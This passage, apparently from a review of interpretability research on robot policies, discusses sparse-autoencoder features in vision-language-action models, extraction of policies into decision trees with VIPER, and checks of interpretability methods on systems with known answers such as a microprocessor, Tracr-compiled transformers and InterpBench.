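The percentage of features that are memorised also doesn't measure how much of the robot's behaviour is memorised. Suppose a layer has 2,000 memorised features, each active in 2% of recordings, and 32 general ones, each active in 90%. A typical recording then activates about 40 memorised and 29 general features. Memorised features make up 98% of the dictionary but only 58% of the features active in that recording, and even the 58% figure doesn't show which features influence the arm.

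The 97.4% and the 89.2% include features from the last layer of π0.5's vision-language part, which can't influence the model. When Swann and colleagues steered this layer, the arm's path didn't change. Jin and colleagues explain that π0.5 discards the layer's final output before the action expert can use it.

### Hovering over the soup

To test what a feature does, Swann and colleagues added its direction to the activations at every position, starting from the tenth step of a simulated rollout:

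y′ = y + αv

Here y is the list of activations, v is the feature's direction and α sets the strength.

One general feature is normally active when the gripper is above an object and about to grasp it. When the team strengthened this feature in three tasks, with a bowl, a moka pot and a can of alphabet soup, the arm approached the object and hovered over it without picking it up. Another feature is normally active while the robot carries an object to its destination. When the team strengthened it in three tasks, the arm skipped the grasp and went straight to the destination. In the soup task, the arm ran into the basket and pushed it aside.

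In both cases the arm did what the feature's normal activity would suggest, which is good evidence that these two features can influence behaviour. But the team tested only in simulation and reported example rollouts rather than success rates. Many other features with a clear meaning had little or no predictable effect when strengthened. Strengthening memorised features sometimes pushed the arm in one direction and sometimes seemed to make it repeat a memorised behaviour. The steering tests therefore don't show that the classifier sorted thousands of other features correctly.

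### Longer fine-tuning and knowledge insulation

Fine-tuning for longer might make a network rely more on particular recordings. Swann and colleagues compared versions of π0.5 at several stages of fine-tuning on DROID. As training went on, features appeared in fewer recordings and stayed active for longer. The team associates both changes with memorisation.

They also examined a model trained with *knowledge insulation*, a method that limits how much training on robot movements can change the vision-language part, for example by blocking the gradient from the action expert. The median probability that a feature was general changed only slightly.

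| Training | Median P(general) |
|---|---|
| 10,000 steps | 0.190 |
| 30,000 steps | 0.181 |
| 60,000 steps | 0.179 |
| 90,000 steps | 0.181 |
| Knowledge insulation | 0.206 |

The team calls these shifts subtle and says they need more rigorous evaluation. The comparison includes only one insulated model, so the difference might not come from insulation. According to the appendix, the 97.4% and 89.2% figures came from released versions of π0.5 that were also trained with knowledge insulation, so the method evidently doesn't prevent most features from counting as memorised.

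Mai, Zhu and Do (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, extended the classification to world action models, which also predict future scenes. They kept the four measures and added three about the future: whether a feature's direction resembles later activations, whether the feature stays active over the following steps, and how well it predicts upcoming movements. This let them divide general features into reactive ones, which describe the present, and predictive ones. Predictive structure was clearest in models that generate a future scene before choosing their movements.

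### Features tied to physical events

Swann and colleagues started from a feature's activity and then looked for its meaning in the recordings. Jin and colleagues instead started by identifying events in the gripper's motion, then searched for features that changed at those moments.

Their program reduced each gripper path to the fewest points that could be joined by straight lines and still stay close to the original path. This gave about four to seven points per rollout, typically where the gripper turned to approach, grasp or release something. The program then grouped similar points using the camera images, the robot's state and the task's progress, and discarded groups that occurred in fewer than half of a task's rollouts. A feature scored highly if it spiked, switched on or switched off within five steps of an event.

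To test the features, the team set one at a time to zero and ran the robot. Putting an SAE's imperfect reconstruction into the network can disrupt the robot by itself, so they added only the difference that the edit made:

h′ = h + x̂(edited code) − x̂(original code)

where h is the original list of activations. Anything the SAE had failed to capture therefore stayed in place. The table gives success rates after the edit, averaged over the features tested.

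| Features set to zero, one at a time | OpenVLA, last layer | π0.5, vision-language layer 11 | π0.5, action expert layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0% | 96.8% | 96.4% |
| Features that change at events | 48.8% | 94.2% | 0.0% |
| Features most active near events | 63.8% | 94.7% | 0.2% |
| Features most active overall | 63.5% | 94.0% | 0.0% |
| Random active features | 68.7% | 95.8% | 88.3% |

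In OpenVLA, the features that changed at events mattered more than those that were just very active. In π0.5, how the features were ranked made little difference. Removing a single feature from the vision-language part had little effect, but removing any highly ranked feature from the action expert stopped the robot from working. This is evidence that those features are necessary, but not that each one represents a particular event.

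Changing a feature's strength can have a milder effect. In two simulated bowl tasks, amplifying a feature of the action expert by 50% made the arm lift the bowl 6.1 and 7.2 cm higher on average, and every rollout succeeded. One of these features was chosen at random, so the event ranking isn't the only way to find useful features.

Jin and colleagues' method doesn't replace classifying features as general or memorised, because a feature that changes when the robot grasps an object may do so in every kitchen or only in one. The method also misses events that leave the gripper's path unchanged, such as an object slipping.

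### Averaging and discrete outputs

Swann and colleagues averaged activations over image and text positions partly because storing all of them for one layer would have taken about 3.5 terabytes. Grant and colleagues instead averaged over the positions in a chunk of movements, which made π0.5 fail. They ran five VLAs on SAE reconstructions with and without this averaging and got the following success rates.

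| Model | Separate positions | Averaged positions |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 81% | 3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 80% | 7% |
| X-VLA | 51% | 80% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 80% | 83% |
| SmolVLA | 67.2% | 66.4% |

Averaging severely hurt two models' performance but was harmless or even helpful for the others. When Grant and colleagues instead kept the part of the activations that the SAE had missed, as Jin and colleagues did, averaging no longer made OpenVLA-OFT fail. The drop in performance therefore depends on both the averaging and how researchers put the reconstruction back.

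Discrete outputs cause a separate failure. Like Jin and colleagues, Grant and colleagues found that the original OpenVLA failed when a reconstruction was inserted. Grant and colleagues saw this at every layer except the last. OpenVLA-OFT, which outputs continuous values, still succeeded in 80% of rollouts with separate positions. This fits Jin and colleagues' view that OpenVLA's bins cause the failure.

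Swann and colleagues averaged over other positions and didn't replace the network's activations with reconstructions, so neither result directly contradicts their classification. But an average over the whole image can't show which object a feature responds to. When they kept text positions separate and averaged only within each image, they found fewer than ten general features per layer, and the features were harder to interpret.

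### Features with more than one dimension

An SAE gives each feature a single direction and a single number. That is enough for "gripper closed", but a position in space needs three numbers, so an SAE may represent it with many features, each active in one small region.

Suppose it divides a 60 cm square table into 5 cm squares, with one feature for each of the 144 squares. If each feature is active once in 5% of recordings, with a peak of 0.5 and a run length of 0.1, the LIBERO formula gives it a 0.12 probability of being general. The classifier would label all 144 features memorised, although together they represent position anywhere on the table. It isn't clear how many of Swann and colleagues' memorised features are parts of a general representation like this one.

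Robot networks represent some quantities in several dimensions. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) examined MolmoBot, a VLA trained in simulation, by changing one physical quantity at a time. The positions of the gripper and the target each occupied three dimensions. The distance between them is a single number, but the network represented it along two nearly perpendicular directions, one for distances below 15 cm and one for greater distances. Removing the direction for long distances left short distances readable, and vice versa. π0.5 and another VLA showed similar patterns on DROID recordings.

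The study also shows how easily a feature can be mislabelled. When the researchers froze the arm as it reached for an object, the activations shifted towards those for grasping, and the policy commanded a closed gripper more often. A feature labelled "grasping" may therefore respond partly to the arm standing still.

*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) replaces single directions with blocks, usually of three directions, that switch on or off together. If a block's numbers are 0.3, 0.4 and 0, their combined length is 0.5, which measures how strongly the feature is present. The proportions between the numbers can represent the feature's value, such as a position.

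The researchers trained both kinds of dictionary on about 52 million activations without averaging. They told a robot to put one object in a basket while steering it towards another. With block features, the robot put the other object in the basket in 56 of 60 trials, compared with 45 of 60 with SAE features. But SAEs did better in a test that edited image positions. On new scenes, their edits reproduced 97.3% of the effect of replacing the activations outright, compared with 84.6% for standard blocks, although SAEs needed more features. Single directions are therefore still useful, even if they split up some quantities.

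### From a feature back to its recordings

The same team also used a feature to investigate where a behaviour came from. They found a block feature in π0.5 that is active when the robot misses a grasp and tries again. They located the moments in DROID when this feature was active, then fine-tuned the base model again without training it on the actions around those moments. This removed 1.38% of the training signal.

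The researchers tested the new policy by closing the gripper before it had grasped anything and timing how long it took to reopen. They also tested the policy on ordinary tasks without this interference.

| Training | Time to reopen | Success in ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| All actions | 3.13 s | 90% |
| Random actions left out | 4.34 s | 100% |
| Actions chosen by an influence method left out | 5.74 s | 100% |
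| Actions chosen by the feature left out | 12.93 s | 100% |

The times are averages of 15 trials, and the success rates come from 20. The paper's text gives somewhat different times for five trials, 1.89 seconds with all actions and 14.25 seconds without those chosen using the feature. In both sets of results, the time is longer without those actions.

Like the CUPID experiments, this comes close to the ideal test for learned behaviour. Classifying the feature as general or memorised couldn't have provided that evidence. The gripper still reopened after about 13 seconds, so the robot may also have learned this recovery from other recordings or from its earlier training.

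## Rewriting a learned policy as readable rules

*Policy extraction*, also called distillation, produces a readable copy of the whole policy, whereas probes and features describe small parts of a network. An engineer runs the network, records its inputs and outputs at every step, and fits a decision tree, a formula or a short program to the recording.

For the cup-carrying arm, she might record 10,000 steps, each with the distance to the nearest person, the height of the gripper and the speed that the network chose, fast or slow. A tree-fitting program tries many thresholds on each input, keeps the one that best separates the fast steps from the slow ones, and repeats this within each group. The result might be:

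- If the nearest person is less than 0.9 metres away, move slowly.
- Otherwise, if the gripper is less than 5 cm above the tray, move slowly.
- Otherwise, move fast.

*Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation* (2026) defines *fidelity* as the percentage of inputs on which the readable copy chooses the same action as the original policy, and distillation as the search for the readable policy with the highest fidelity.

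### VIPER

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, the best-known method for extracting decision trees. VIPER deals with two problems that arise when a tree simply imitates recordings of a network.

One problem is that the tree's behaviour can drift away from the network's. Suppose the tree matches the network on every recorded step but one, where it moves the arm a centimetre too far to the left. The recording has no example of what to do from this new position, so the tree's next choice may be worse. Further recordings of the network won't help much, because the network doesn't put the arm there. Bastani and colleagues therefore let the tree control the system and record what the network *would* have done in each state the tree reaches, an idea they took from an earlier algorithm, DAgger. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues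 (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, later confirmed that this method works better than imitating the network's own runs.

The other problem is that some mistakes cost far more than others. VIPER gives each state s the weight

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) is the total reward to expect if the policy takes action a in state s and then follows the network. V(s) is the total reward to expect if it follows the network from state s onward, and "min" picks the worst available action. The weight is therefore the expected reward lost by taking the worst action instead of following the network. With nobody near the arm, moving fast might have an expected reward of 10 and moving slowly 9.8, so the weight is 0.2. Near a person, moving slowly might have an expected reward of 9 and moving fast −11, because of a penalty for collisions,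 so the weight is 20.

The full procedure is as follows.

1. Run the current policy for several rollouts. In the first round this is the network, and afterwards it is the latest tree.
2. Record the network's choice in every state reached.
3. Add these records to the ones from earlier rounds.
4. Draw a training set at random, with each record's chance of selection proportional to w(s). In the example, a step near a person is 100 times as likely to be drawn as an ordinary one.
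5. Fit a tree to this set and return to step 1.
6. After the last round, test all the trees and keep the best.

| Task | Network's score | Tree's score | Nodes in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a moving cart | 200 (the maximum) | 200 | 3 |
| Simplified Pong | 250 (the maximum) | 250 | 31 |
| Atari Pong | 21 (the maximum) | 21 | 769 |
| Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot | 4,189 | 4,014 | 9,757 |

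Each node is either a comparison or a final action, so balancing the pole takes only one comparison. Without weighting choices by importance, DAgger needed 7,967 nodes for a perfect score in Atari Pong, because it also added branches for choices that hardly mattered.

The half-cheetah's tree has nearly 4,900 endpoints. An engineer can trace any single decision through it, but she can't keep the whole tree in her head. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticises VIPER for this, and *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) addresses it by cutting branches step by step and measuring how much each cut reduces the reward. The Atari tree also had an easier task than the network it copied, because it received seven numbers, including the position and speed of the ball, instead of images. It therefore can't explain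 how the network found the ball.

### Where the copy disagrees

A single fidelity figure can hide the disagreements that matter most. Suppose a person is near the arm in 500 of the 10,000 recorded steps, and the engineer must choose between two trees.

| | Agreement on 9,500 ordinary steps | Agreement on 500 steps near a person | Overall fidelity | Fidelity with VIPER's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
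| Tree A | 98% | 60% | 96.1% | 66% |
| Tree B | 95% | 100% | 95.3% | 99% |

Tree A's overall fidelity is 0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 60% = 96.1%, slightly higher than tree B's, but tree A makes a different choice from the network in 200 of the 500 steps near a person. If a step near a person counts 100 times as much as an ordinary one, as in the example above, tree B is clearly better. An engineer without such weights can report fidelity separately for each situation she cares about.

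Bastani and colleagues constructed a more extreme case, with a row of positions and a reward near each end. The best policy moves left almost to the end, then steps down and collects the larger reward. A copy that always moves left matches the best policy at every step but one, yet gets no reward. It does worse than a copy that always moves right, which differs from the best policy at nearly every step but gets almost as much reward, because the reward on the right is only slightly smaller.

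Garrido-Merchán (2026) shows in *From Black Box to Executable Logic* how to calculate the loss directly when a task has few enough states to list. For every state where the copy and the network disagree, he multiplies the reward the copy's choice gives up by how often the network visits that state. On a task with 16,944 states, the resulting limit on the loss was typically about 13,700 times tighter than one based on the disagreement rate alone. Nobody can list every state of a robot arm and the people around it, so an engineer would have to estimate these quantities from rollouts.

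### Walking as trees, curves and formulas

Acero and Li (2024), in *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Policies for Interpretable Robot Locomotion*, applied extraction to a more realistic robot, a simulated four-legged Unitree A1. They trained a network for each of four gaits, using 205 hours of simulated experience per gait, and then made three kinds of copy from only ten minutes of simulated walking.

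- *Boosted trees* are a series of small trees whose outputs are added together, each correcting the errors of the ones before it.
- *Additive models* are sums of curves, each showing how the command depends on one input, with some terms for pairs of inputs.
- *Formulas* come from a search that repeatedly alters and recombines expressions such as sines and products, keeping the ones that fit best.

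Joint commands are continuous, so exact agreement would be rare, and Acero and Li measured the match with R² instead.

| Copy | Walk | Trot | Pace | Bound | Reward when running alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 2% to over 10% above the network |
| Additive models | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 2% to nearly 7% above the network in trot, pace and bound |
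| Formulas | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.66 | Unusable after a couple of gait cycles |

The formulas did well when the network still took every second action, and in two gaits this mixture beat the network by 10% or more, but the formulas failed on their own. A test in which the network keeps correcting the formulas is therefore weak evidence that they can control walking without it.

Acero and Li's trees and additive models are good replacements for the network, but their higher rewards show that they don't behave exactly like it. The two kinds of model both copy the network accurately, yet they provide different explanations of what it responds to. For most joints, the boosted trees relied most on the robot's own previous commands. At 50 commands a second, each command is close to the last, so the previous command predicts the next one well but doesn't explain much about why a leg moves. The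 additive models ranked different inputs highest.

### Networks small enough to read

Other researchers tried to avoid extraction by building networks that people could read from the start. Lechner, Hasani and Grosu (2018), in *Neuronal Circuit Policies*, borrowed the circuit that moves the worm *C. elegans* forwards or backwards when it is touched. They kept the wiring between the circuit's nine types of neuron and trained the connection strengths by making random changes and keeping those that raised the score. The circuit learned several simple control tasks, including balancing a pole, and after training in simulation it parked a real wheeled robot.

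With so few neurons, the team could plot each one and describe its role. In the pole task, one chain of neurons stopped the pole from falling left and another stopped it from falling right, while two "command" neurons competed with each other, much as they do in the worm. In a task about driving a car up a hill, the same two neurons only partly opposed each other, so their roles depended on training as well as wiring. The circuit could take only two inputs that range from negative to positive and produce one such output, so Lechner and colleagues had to choose tasks that fitted it.

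Wang and colleagues later measured how readable such networks are. They compared six designs, including two successors of the worm circuit called neural circuit policies (NCPs) and closed-form continuous-time models (CfCs). For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree that predicted its activity from the state of the robot. Each path through the tree is a set of conditions, such as "the back leg is forward and the front leg is swinging", and the team treated it as one strategy. They then calculated three measures:

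- *Response variance* is how much the neuron's activity varies while the robot stays on one path. Lower is better.
- *Mutual information gap* is how much more the most informative neuron reveals about a path than the second most informative. If two neurons reveal equally much, the gap is close to zero. A correction allows for paths that tend to occur together.
- *Modularity* is high if a neuron is informative about one path and uninformative about the rest.

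The tasks were swinging up a pendulum, making the half-cheetah robot run, and keeping a simulated car in its lane using camera images. NCPs did best overall. In the running task, their neurons needed an average of 3.9 paths each, compared with 5.6 to 6.0 for the other designs. In the driving task, their mutual information gap was 0.39, compared with 0.20 for the next best design. CfCs, the other successor, had no such advantage. One NCP neuron in the half-cheetah followed the phases of the robot's stride, and another was most active when the robot was about to trip.

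Two members of the team had helped to develop NCPs. The team judged readability by the size of the explanations and did not ask people to read them, although an earlier study had found that people respond faster to smaller ones. Like a probe, a tree for one neuron can show that the neuron is active when the robot trips, but not that the robot uses this activity to recover. In the driving task, a separate, less readable vision network processed the images before they reached the neurons the team examined.

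### Larger policies

Kohler and colleagues made about 40,000 copies of trained networks, in forms including trees, linear formulas and smaller networks. The copies almost always matched the originals on simple control tasks, but performed worse on average on simulated robots and Atari games. That average includes some very small copies, so it doesn't contradict Acero and Li's better results. Kohler and colleagues measured readability without human readers, by rewriting every copy as plain code without loops and recording its length and running time. A large tree can be quick to follow for one decision but very long to read in full. They cite an argument that a compact network may be easier to understand than a very deep tree.

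The number of inputs is a more basic obstacle. A tree compares one input at a time, so it can only approximate a diagonal boundary with a staircase. Garrido-Merchán proved that with B steps per input and d inputs, the number of rules can grow at least in proportion to B to the power of d − 1. With ten steps per input, that factor is about 1,000 for four inputs and about a million for seven. A small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has more than 150,000 inputs.

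Rules therefore need inputs that already mean something. In *Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025), a vision-language model supplies such inputs by naming features in the images, and a tree then chooses the action. Garrido-Merchán's own method writes rules about relations between objects, as a program in the logic language Prolog. In a grid game where the player must fetch a key and open a door, nine rules extracted on an 8-by-8 grid also worked on 6-by-6 and 16-by-16 grids, with scores close to the network's. Trees that used the coordinates of each square scored zero on the new grids. They failed because their rules depended on coordinates, but someone who saw only those trees might have concluded that the network had memorised positions.

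Researchers mostly distil large robot policies for reasons other than readability. *SymVD* (2026) describes distillation of vision-language-action models as transferring knowledge to a compact student model, but a smaller network may be as opaque as the original. Belli, Modugno and colleagues (2026) came somewhat closer to readable rules in *Learning Reusable Hybrid Motion Priors for Humanoid Locomotion from Motion Imitation*. They distilled a humanoid's walking policy into a network that builds its movements from a fixed list of learned codes, and ran it on a real Unitree G1. The number of coding stages in use affects which gaits are available, so an engineer can read part of the structure, but another network still turns the codes into movements.

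### What a matching rule says about origin

Like a test from outside, an extracted decision tree shows only what the policy does, so the engineer can't use it to determine whether the behaviour was learned or programmed. Suppose she extracts the rule "if a person is less than 0.9 metres away, slow down" with perfect fidelity. She would get the same tree from hand-written code as from a network that had learned to slow down from demonstrations.

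In experiments with balancing a pole on a cart, Bastani and colleagues extracted one tree from a trained network and another from a conventional control algorithm that calculates its commands from a model of the cart. Three nodes were enough for each tree, although the second ended in formulas rather than fixed actions. Learned behaviour can therefore fit in a short tree, while a hand-written path planner could easily require thousands of branches, so the size of a tree is no evidence of whether the behaviour was learned or programmed.

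A rule that matches the recordings may not be the one the network follows. If everyone in the recordings approached from the tray side, "person within 0.9 metres" and "person on the tray side" would fit equally well, and the tree-fitting program would have to pick one arbitrarily. To find out which rule describes the network better, the engineer has to run the network again with someone close to the arm on the other side.

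The tree can also use only the inputs people give it. If Pomerleau had fitted a tree to his driving network using the curve of the road and the position of the vehicle, it might have predicted the steering very well without mentioning grass. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their work, where people chose in advance which states the trees could use. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) adds a step in which a language model writes explanations based on an extracted tree. If the tree contains the wrong rule, the explanation will probably be wrong too, even if it sounds natural.

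### Checking, proving and replacing

Extracted rules are still useful for deciding what to test. If the arm's tree contains a branch for people in blue jackets, the engineer can test the network with jackets of other colours, which she might not otherwise have thought to do.

Trees are also much easier to verify formally, which means proving that a property holds for every state in a given range. For simplified Pong, Bastani and colleagues wrote the ball's movement and the tree's choices as one set of linear conditions. They then used Z3, a program that searches for a case satisfying such conditions, to look for a starting position from which the paddle would miss the ball. Z3 found one near the edge of the screen, where the paddle moved back and forth and could miss. After the team added a node to the tree for this situation, Z3 proved in under five seconds that the paddle never misses.

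In another test, researchers calculated how far the inputs in Atari Pong could change before the chosen action changed. This took under three seconds per state for the decision tree. For a neural network trained to play the same game, a verification tool needed between 12 and 649 seconds for four of the states and hadn't finished the fifth after an hour.

These proofs apply to the tree and depend on an accurate model of its surroundings. The original network did not have the fault that Z3 found in simplified Pong, but Bastani and colleagues point out that they couldn't tell whether it had others. Proving that the tree is safe doesn't show that the network is safe, so the proof protects people only if the tree controls the robot in the network's place. For the cup-carrying arm, the engineers would also need a model of how people move and a way to measure the distance to them. If a second network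 estimates that distance from camera images, the tree's rule is readable but depends on a number from another black box.

Behaviour learned by a network is still learned after a tree replaces the network. The threshold of 0.9 metres would now be in a file that anyone can read and edit, but it came from the network's training. If an engineer changes it to two metres, that threshold becomes programmed. The repaired Pong tree already contains both kinds of behaviour, because people wrote the one decision at the top and the 31 nodes below it came from training.

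## Checking the methods on systems whose program is known

When an engineer labels a feature "person nearby", she can't look up whether the label is right, because nobody knows how the robot's network works. But she can test her method on a system that people designed and fully understand, and see whether it recovers the design.

### Three video games on one chip

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard methods from brain research to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I. Atari's games console used an almost identical chip. Hobbyists and engineers had already mapped the connections between the 6502's 3,510 transistors, or electronic switches, so Jonas and Kording could simulate the chip exactly and interfere with any part of it.

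The researchers ran three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They disabled one transistor at a time by forcing it to stay on, and checked whether the chip still drew the game's first image.

| Games that failed to start | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to one more than 3,510.)

The chip has no special parts for Donkey Kong, even though 186 of its transistors each stopped only one game when disabled. It reads an instruction from memory, carries it out, for example by adding two numbers, and reads the next one. Suppose a transistor carries a digit when a sum gets large enough, and only Donkey Kong needs such a sum while starting up. Disabling that transistor will stop only Donkey Kong, although it does arithmetic and a fourth game might need it too. Jonas and Kording call the apparent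 finding of game-specific transistors "grossly misleading".

Recordings of the chip's activity were also misleading. Some transistors switched much more often when the last pixel drawn had a certain brightness, but the five shown in the paper have no direct role in setting the brightness. Another method estimated which regions of the chip influence which. It correctly found that the registers, which store numbers, affect the accumulator, which holds results, but in the game Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. Someone who didn't know the chip's design could not have told the correct result from the incorrect one.

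An engineer who disables parts of a robot's network can make the same mistake. Suppose switching off one neuron stops the arm from placing a cup but not from opening a drawer or folding a towel. She might call it a cup neuron, even if it helps rotate the wrist and only the cup task needs that rotation. Jonas and Kording think their test would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. The engineer can do something similar by having the arm only rotate its wrist.

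A chip differs from a neural network, however. A small team designed it in separate modules, and one stuck transistor can crash it, whereas a network often spreads a function across many neurons. The simulation also covered only the start of each game. The study is good evidence that these methods can mislead, but it can't show how often they mislead in a trained network.

### Compiling a program into weights

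Researchers can build a neural network that runs a known program. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that translates a program into the weights of a transformer. The program must be written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer.

The main example is a three-step program that reads a row of letters and calculates, at each position, what fraction of the letters so far are "x".

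1. Mark every "x" with 1 and every other letter with 0.
2. For each position, select that position and all earlier ones.
3. Average the marks at the selected positions.

| Position | Letter | Mark | Marks selected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | a | 0 | 1, 0 | 1/2 |
| 3 | c | 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1/3 |
| 4 | x | 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 |

In the compiled network, each position has a list of 14 numbers. Twelve describe the input, such as the letter and its position. The other two start at zero and are reserved for the mark and the result.

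Tracr turns step 1 into a feedforward layer that works like a lookup table and writes a 1 wherever the letter is "x". Steps 2 and 3 become an attention layer. Attention gives every position a score, then converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. Here the selected positions score 1 and the others 0, and Tracr multiplies the scores by 100 before the conversion. An unselected position's share is then smaller than a selected position's by a factor of e^100, or about 10^43. At the third letter, the first three positions therefore each get a share of almost exactly one third, and the weighted average of 1, 0 and 0 is 1/3.

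The result is a working transformer that nobody trained. Its behaviour is programmed under the definition based on training data, even though the file contains only weights. Finding a neural network inside a robot therefore isn't enough to show that the robot's behaviour was learned.

Compiled weights are much easier to interpret than trained ones. Most of them are zero, and every quantity in the program has its own place in the list, so there is no superposition. Lindner and colleagues therefore recommend treating a test on compiled networks as a minimum requirement for a method.

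The researchers also tried to make the networks more realistic by training them to use fewer numbers per position. The program for counting "x" still worked with six instead of 14. A compressed sorting network also sorted almost perfectly, but its layers no longer produced the same outputs as the original's, with an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8. The original had used a separate slot for each position an item could move to, while the compressed network apparently used a single number. Even this limited training had changed how the network worked, so the written program no longer described it exactly.

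### Scoring methods against known answers

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained networks to stay close to a chosen program. They ran the program and the network on the same input, then replaced an intermediate value in both with the corresponding value from a different input. They penalised the network if the two outputs differed. They also replaced activations in parts of the network that had no role in the program, and penalised any change in the output. Without this penalty, those parts took over some of the computation.

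Networks trained this way have weights distributed much like those of ordinary trained networks. InterpBench contains 86 of them, of which 85 follow known programs compiled with Tracr. The other follows a simplified version of a mechanism that researchers had proposed for the language model GPT-2.

The team used 16 of the networks to test five methods for finding which internal connections matter to the output. They scored each method by how reliably it ranked the real connections above the irrelevant ones. The two leading methods scored too closely to say which is better. One, ACDC, tests the effect of each connection by intervening on it, and the other is a version of attribution patching that averages the gradient over ten points. Ordinary attribution patching, the shortcut that ranked π0.5's layers unreliably, did poorly here too. But the gradients in these networks were unusually small,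 possibly because the team had trained them until they made no errors, so the shortcut may do better on typical networks.

Testing on systems with known answers changed the result of one comparison. Earlier researchers had compared ACDC with a method called subnetwork probing, mostly on mechanisms that people had worked out by hand, and found the two about equally good. On InterpBench, ACDC was clearly better, and the probability of chance alone producing such a gap was about 0.0004.

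Even these answers aren't completely certain. When Gupta and colleagues set parts of the networks to zero, instead of replacing their activations with those from another input, parts outside the known program also affected the output. They say the answers may therefore not be entirely correct, but also that many researchers consider setting parts to zero unreliable. This matters for robots because Jin and colleagues tested features of VLAs by setting them to zero. InterpBench's networks are also very small, and each runs only one program.

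### Thousands of explanations for one network

Checking a method against a known program is most useful if only one explanation is correct. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether only one explanation meets the usual criteria for a good one in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute "exclusive or", which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true.

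A robot could use this function to detect a faulty sensor. If two sensors watch the same area and only one reports a person, one of them must be wrong, and the arm should stop. There are at least two ways to write the rule:

- Stop if at least one sensor reports a person, but not if both do.
- Stop if only the left sensor reports a person, or if only the right one does.

The two rules give the same answer for every input but calculate different things on the way.

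Méloux and colleagues searched for explanations in two ways. In one, they looked for parts of the network that still computed the function perfectly when the rest was deleted, and found 85. For each part, they listed every way of interpreting its neurons as logical operations that fitted the neurons' activity. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per part, or 45,543 in total.

In the other search, the researchers started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that could be carrying out their steps. A match counted as perfect if replacing the neurons' activity always had the effect the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

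The number of explanations grew with the size of the network. When the team increased each hidden layer from two to five neurons, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first kind of search and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, although the decrease levelled off after four functions. This is mildly encouraging for robots, whose networks do many things, but none of the networks had only one explanation under the first search.

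The totals count the same algorithm in two different places as two explanations. The first search also shows only that a part *could* do the job alone, not that the whole network relies on it. In Méloux and colleagues' experiments, preferring the simplest explanation did not solve the problem of multiple explanations. They suggest a stricter standard that also requires researchers to justify leaving the other parts out, for instance by showing that changing them has no effect. InterpBench's second penalty enforces much the same requirement during training.

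They also point out that some people may not need a unique explanation, as long as the one they have lets them predict and control the network. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) similarly argues that the best explanation depends partly on what it will be used for. If an engineer only wants to know when the arm will stop, either of the two rules will do. Suppose instead that the left sensor is broken, and she wants the arm to ignore its false reports but still stop when only the right sensor reports a person. If the network follows the second rule, she can switch off the part that detects "only the left", but under the first rule no such part exists and her edit will fail.

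### Features from random weights

A method can also produce findings from a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They compared the trained models with copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. In some copies, the random numbers had the same average and spread as the trained weights.

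To score a feature, a separate language model read examples of text that activated the feature and wrote a short description, such as "words about time". The model then used the description to judge whether the right words were marked in other examples. The team scored 100 features from each SAE.

For the largest Pythia model, the scores from the trained and random versions overlapped. This can happen because a random network converts the word "cup" into the same arbitrary pattern of activations every time it occurs. An SAE can find that pattern, and "the word cup" then correctly describes the feature, even though the network has learned nothing about cups. As a control, the team fed a trained model fresh random numbers for each word, even when a word was repeated. The scores then fell nearly to chance.

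The scores did not reflect one difference between the random and trained networks. Features in the random networks tended to respond to one word or a few, even in late layers, while features in the trained models became less tied to particular words from layer to layer. Heap and colleagues argue that a high average score is not enough to show that SAEs find anything of value in trained models, but they don't claim that SAEs find nothing of value there.

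Some results do show a difference between trained and random networks. Bricken and colleagues found in 2023 that such scores separated the two in networks with a single layer, and random versions of the smallest models also scored relatively low in Heap's tests. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones when the data was chess games. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is different because its concepts are rare and closely tied to particular words. It isn't obvious whether a robot's camera images are more like language or chess in this respect.

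Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested SAEs on artificial activations in which they had planted 3,200 known features. Each sample was a list of 100 numbers that combined about 20 of the features. When some features occurred much more often than others, as in real networks, four types of SAE each reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. The fourth, TopK, which Swann and colleagues used for robots, recovered 43%. All four found mainly the most common features. If people appear in very few of the cup-carrying arm's recordings, an SAE might therefore reproduce its activations well without an entry for "person nearby".

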